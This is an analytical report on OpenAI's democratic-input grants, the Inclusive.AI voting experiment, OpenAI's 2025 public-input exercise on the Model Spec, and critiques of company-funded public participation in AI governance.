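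Bridging does not solve one problem in the lesson about polarized groups. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and they strongly disliked the outcomes of majority voting. Ranking answers by their lowest support in any demographic group would not necessarily help them, because they share an opinion but may be spread across every age group and party. Quadratic voting with equal tokens would not help them either, because it favors people who spread their votes.

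### What the report says about Inclusive.AI

OpenAI first mentions Inclusive.AI for letting people show how strongly they felt by dividing voting tokens among "many statements" instead of casting a single vote. This is broadly right, although the ballot had only four options.

In the second mention, OpenAI says the team found that people see voting methods as fairer and more democratic when the methods show how strongly voters feel and give everyone an equal say. The experiment cannot support the part about strength of feeling, because both voting rules let people show it by dividing their tokens, and no group cast ordinary votes for comparison.

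OpenAI probably meant quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 grant report that quadratic voting with equal tokens was rated the most democratic. OpenAI seems to have put this into plainer words that describe weighted ranked voting equally well. Even for quadratic voting, OpenAI's sentence is only partly right, since participants rated that method higher for fairness but lower on some other measures of democracy.

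The part about an equal say has better evidence, because people with equal tokens were much less worried about unexpected outcomes. But this doesn't show that they found the process fairer. The survey also asked whether voting power was distributed equitably, and Sharma and colleagues do not list a significant effect of equal tokens on the answers.

The lessons also do not mention what Inclusive.AI's participants wanted from DALL·E or that the project had fewer participants than OpenAI required.

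Other teams' less convenient findings are missing too. In its own article about the report, Rappler says its participants found discussions led by people more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy than those led by AI. It also found that language models struggled to write enforceable policies. In its lessons, OpenAI mentions only Rappler's difficulties with transcription, though it acknowledges that some participants in the program were nervous about using AI to write policy.

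The largest omission is that none of the five lessons describes a test of a model changed to follow participants' decisions, although OpenAI had chosen questions that allowed such a test.

OpenAI instead made two promises about future work, which it assigned to a new "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system to collect public input on model behavior and encode it into OpenAI's products. It would also keep working with outside advisers and the grantees, including on pilots that used the grant prototypes to steer models. OpenAI set no deadline for either promise and did not commit to following the public's recommendations.

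## What OpenAI did next and the case against company-funded participation

OpenAI has since collected public input on how its models should behave, but there is no sign that it has used Inclusive.AI's results or its voting platform. In its main exercise, in August 2025, about 1,000 people ranked sample answers, and OpenAI staff decided what to change in response. Critics see this as the basic problem with company-funded participation, because the company can take advice without giving up any control. That objection also applies to Inclusive.AI, although some other common criticisms fit it less well.

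### From the grants to the Model Spec

The Collective Alignment team that OpenAI had promised in January 2024 was at work by April. In an OpenAI talk that month, *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said it was building the system for public input and incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into the way OpenAI develops and releases models. Lee didn't say which prototypes. The talk covered five of the ten grant projects, including Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning but not Inclusive.AI.

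OpenAI's later work on public input has centered on the Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a major update that February. OpenAI wrote that it had by then been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed draft rules and the models' behavior.

The larger exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, gave their reasons and scored the answers against a list of criteria, to which they could add their own.

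Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, as its list of limitations suggests, a random ranking would match people's choices about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec.

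To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a model look for patterns and draft new wording, and had a researcher read the responses and do the same. The researcher inferred, for example, that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final wording with participants, and it conceded that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

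With this exercise, OpenAI at least partly kept its promise to build a system for public input. But the exercise would not have met the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process, because participants worked alone and OpenAI made the decision.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the 2025 exercise, and it is unclear whether the Collective Alignment team still exists as a separate group.

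### What became of Inclusive.AI

OpenAI also promised to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. Its August 2025 report mentions neither the grantees nor their tools, so it is hard to tell whether any pilot went beyond the work Lee described.

The evidence suggests that Inclusive.AI has not been put to use. Sharma and colleagues report no use in their 2026 paper and write that deploying the system "in the wild" could broaden its impact, which implies that nobody had yet done so. Penn State names OpenAI among the collaborators on the research, but the paper has no OpenAI author. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that AI companies have explored community governance of model behavior without meaningfully adopting it.

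Sharma and Wang also sought money to continue the project. They joined Joel Miller and Chris Kanich, two researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, to ask for donations on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform popular with blockchain projects. They wrote on their *InclusiveAI* page that they wanted to test "plural" quadratic voting, which favors proposals with support from diverse groups. They also planned to let people report unexpected behavior by real AI products and discuss solutions in public. The page shows $38.77 raised but zero contributors.

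The team later ran the presidential debate study. But the 2026 paper still lists stronger identity checks as future work, and there is no sign that the public reporting system went ahead.

### Who controls the question and the answer

Of the outside critics discussed below, only Allen and colleagues name Inclusive.AI. The others write about OpenAI's program or about participation in general, and this report applies their arguments to Inclusive.AI.

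In *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman argues that organizations using AI must commit to acting on what participants decide. Gilman also argues that the public should help set the goals of the process and be involved before the organization has settled on a plan. The usual arrangement gives participants much less power, as Partnership on AI describes it in *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, written for companies new to public engagement. The company can end the engagement whenever it likes and keeps control of the data, while participants may have little or no say over how it uses their input.

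Inclusive.AI fell short of Gilman's standard, since participants chose neither the subject nor, most likely, the options, and their votes did not bind OpenAI.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power a company or government has handed over:

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the company or government decides alone |
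| 1 | Gives advice when asked |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

Inclusive.AI reached Level 1 at most, or Level 0 if OpenAI never took the votes into account. It could not have reached Level 2 even with a willing company, because Level 2 requires a decision the company can implement as written, and the ballot options were too vague for that.

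Ovadya and colleagues also offer the best defense of a non-binding vote. They warn that giving power to a poorly designed process can lock in bad decisions, so an organization should first check that the participants are representative and well informed and that the process can withstand manipulation. Binding OpenAI to the votes of Inclusive.AI's small, informally recruited sample would have been unwise. This is a good argument for starting with advisory participation but a less convincing one for keeping it advisory, and OpenAI's 2025 exercise was still at Level 1.

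Ovadya and colleagues are interested parties. Ovadya and Konya worked on Collective Dialogues, and three of their co-authors, Quan Ze Chen, K. J. Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang, worked on Case Law, another grant project.

Whether Inclusive.AI amounted to participation washing depends partly on what participants believed. One disabled participant doubted that developers would "do the right thing", citing commercial pressure, lack of time and the view that disabled users' needs are too much work. Most participants were more hopeful about what would happen to their input. Sharma and colleagues write that they stressed the importance of taking part, but they don't say in the main text whether they told participants that OpenAI was free to ignore the result. If they didn't, that hope may have rested partly on a false impression.

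A company can also benefit from consultation without acting on the results. In the 2024 talk, Lee said that sharing control over AI could increase trust, make severe legislation less likely and help OpenAI sell to local markets. Partnership on AI lists good publicity among companies' motives. Consultation done for these reasons can still be worthwhile, but Level 1 may bring much of the publicity and trust while requiring little of the company, which gives it less reason to go further.

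The Illinois team mainly proposes a "Challenge this Response" button inside products such as ChatGPT. Users who thought an answer was biased, unclear or harmful could flag it, suggest an alternative, discuss it with others and vote on improvements. Sharma and colleagues would also let users, policymakers and regulators write the proposals themselves. This would largely keep the company from choosing the question, but the company could still ignore the votes.

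Gilman would close that gap with legislation that requires participation, gives people enforceable rights to it and sets aside money for it. She would base it on US environmental law, under which federal agencies must assess the effects of major projects and take public comments. Ovadya and colleagues reply that regulation alone is too slow, that governments may be undemocratic and that AI companies operate across borders. But the two approaches are compatible. A law could require a company to publish its reasons for rejecting a vote, for example, without dictating how its model should behave.

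### Whether discussion can scale

Another criticism is that participation becomes shallower as more people take part. Young and colleagues examined this tension in a 2024 article, "Participation versus scale". As *Participatory AI* (2025) summarizes their findings, commercial AI and participatory projects differ in three ways:

- Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory work is spread across many places.
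- Companies define the public through data, while participatory projects let groups define themselves.
- Companies value public input as a means to an end, while participatory projects also value it for its own sake.

Inclusive.AI took about an hour of each participant's time to address a single prompt. A company would need guidance on far more than one prompt, and it could learn little about how to depict a surgeon and a cleaner from a vote about a nurse and a CEO. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) raises a related doubt about whether methods for involving people in one narrow part of a system can work for decisions about its overall purpose and structure.

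Sharma and colleagues cite Young's article and present DAOs as a way to ease the tension. They note that more than 13,000 DAOs existed in 2023 and say their platform can handle many users by keeping discussions off the blockchain. This shows that software can count many votes, but not that many people will deliberate. Allen and colleagues say voter apathy is widespread in blockchain communities.

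A better reply is that people can deliberate in many small groups at once, as they did on a small scale in Inclusive.AI, which had separate forums for each version of the vote. At the team's rate of $40 a person, putting each of 100 questions to 1,000 people would cost $4 million in payments, a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Young and colleagues similarly argue that participation can grow if it gets the kind of infrastructure investment that commercial AI has had.

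Gilman notes that intensive processes tend to have more influence on outcomes but can exclude people, and suggests combining them with broader ones. OpenAI could do this by using a large survey to find where people disagree with the Model Spec, then asking smaller groups to discuss those disagreements. In 2025 it ran the survey but left the discussion to its staff.

### What the blockchain added

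In their survey, Allen and colleagues write that Inclusive.AI and similar projects have not meaningfully explored what a blockchain could offer beyond being "a vehicle for voting". Many of these researchers belong to a research group that works on cryptocurrencies, so the criticism does not come from people hostile to the technology.

They are right, because DALL·E runs on OpenAI's own computers, where a smart contract cannot alter it. Allen and colleagues add that none of the voting methods DAOs use needs a blockchain. An ordinary website can do the calculations, including square roots.

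The project may not have stored its votes on a blockchain. Sharma and colleagues say it did, but Allen and colleagues describe Snapshot, the tool used for the ballot, as an off-chain voting platform. A tamper-proof public record could still be useful if a company had promised to follow a vote, because outsiders could check whether the company kept its promise.

Allen and colleagues suggest how a blockchain might do more. A developer could put down a deposit and lose it if it failed to prove that it had trained a model as voters decided. This would require a reliable way to verify how a company trained a model, and current methods are far from able to do this for the most advanced models. The company would also have to agree to put down the deposit. According to the survey, leading developers have little commercial reason to give up control without pressure from regulators or competitors.

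This weakens the case for using DAOs instead of a simpler system, but not the experiment's comparison of voting rules, which would have worked equally well without a blockchain.

### Fake accounts and large token holders

Token votes also have weaknesses. Allen and colleagues report that in DAOs, people can buy votes, power tends to concentrate among the rich and prominent, and low turnout lets a minority decide. They expect these problems to carry over to votes on AI.

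The risk was small in the Inclusive.AI experiment because the researchers screened participants and handed out the tokens themselves. It would be much greater with a public "Challenge this Response" button, especially if the disputed answer concerned an election or a vaccine.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They propose quadratic voting to guard against large holders, and biometric or physical ID checks to guard against fake accounts. Quadratic voting works only alongside the ID checks, which could deter the people the project most wants to include. About 16% of participants would not disclose a party affiliation, and the researchers say most of them were from the Global South, where revealing political ties can be dangerous.

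In its Gitcoin appeal, the team proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to address this. This cryptographic method could let people show they are real and unique without revealing their identities. Allen and colleagues consider existing solutions of this kind imperfect.

The team's most promising idea is a rotating panel of randomly chosen participants, like a jury. Organizers could give each member one vote, so no one could accumulate tokens, and would need to verify only the people they selected. They could also draw extra members from the groups a decision affects most.

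### Whether the public should decide at all

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the goal of broader participation itself. The paper appeared before OpenAI's program and makes five objections:

- Nothing about AI creates a need for this kind of legitimacy.
- Wider participation overlaps with existing institutions.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally shortsighted and creates new problems.
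- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic.

The claim about overlap fits Inclusive.AI poorly, because existing institutions give little guidance on whom an image generator should show when someone asks for a nurse. The moral objection is more relevant, because several participants defended the stereotyped image, so a vote could endorse a picture that others find demeaning. The demands of taking part may also have affected who did, since most participants had a degree.

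In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to skeptics of democratizing AI in general. They identify eight arguments against it that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks.

Ovadya and colleagues give a more practical test. They think the case for deciding something democratically is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. They would leave most other choices to individual users.

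By this test, Inclusive.AI asked a reasonable question but gave voters the wrong options. Stereotyped images can affect people who never use DALL·E and so cannot opt out. But users could decide for themselves whether to have images tailored to them. The default for users who express no preference does need a collective decision, and it was not on the ballot.

The Be My Eyes dispute, which the team cites, would have been a better test. Blind users relied on the app and may have had few good alternatives, and describing faces also affects the privacy of the people on camera.
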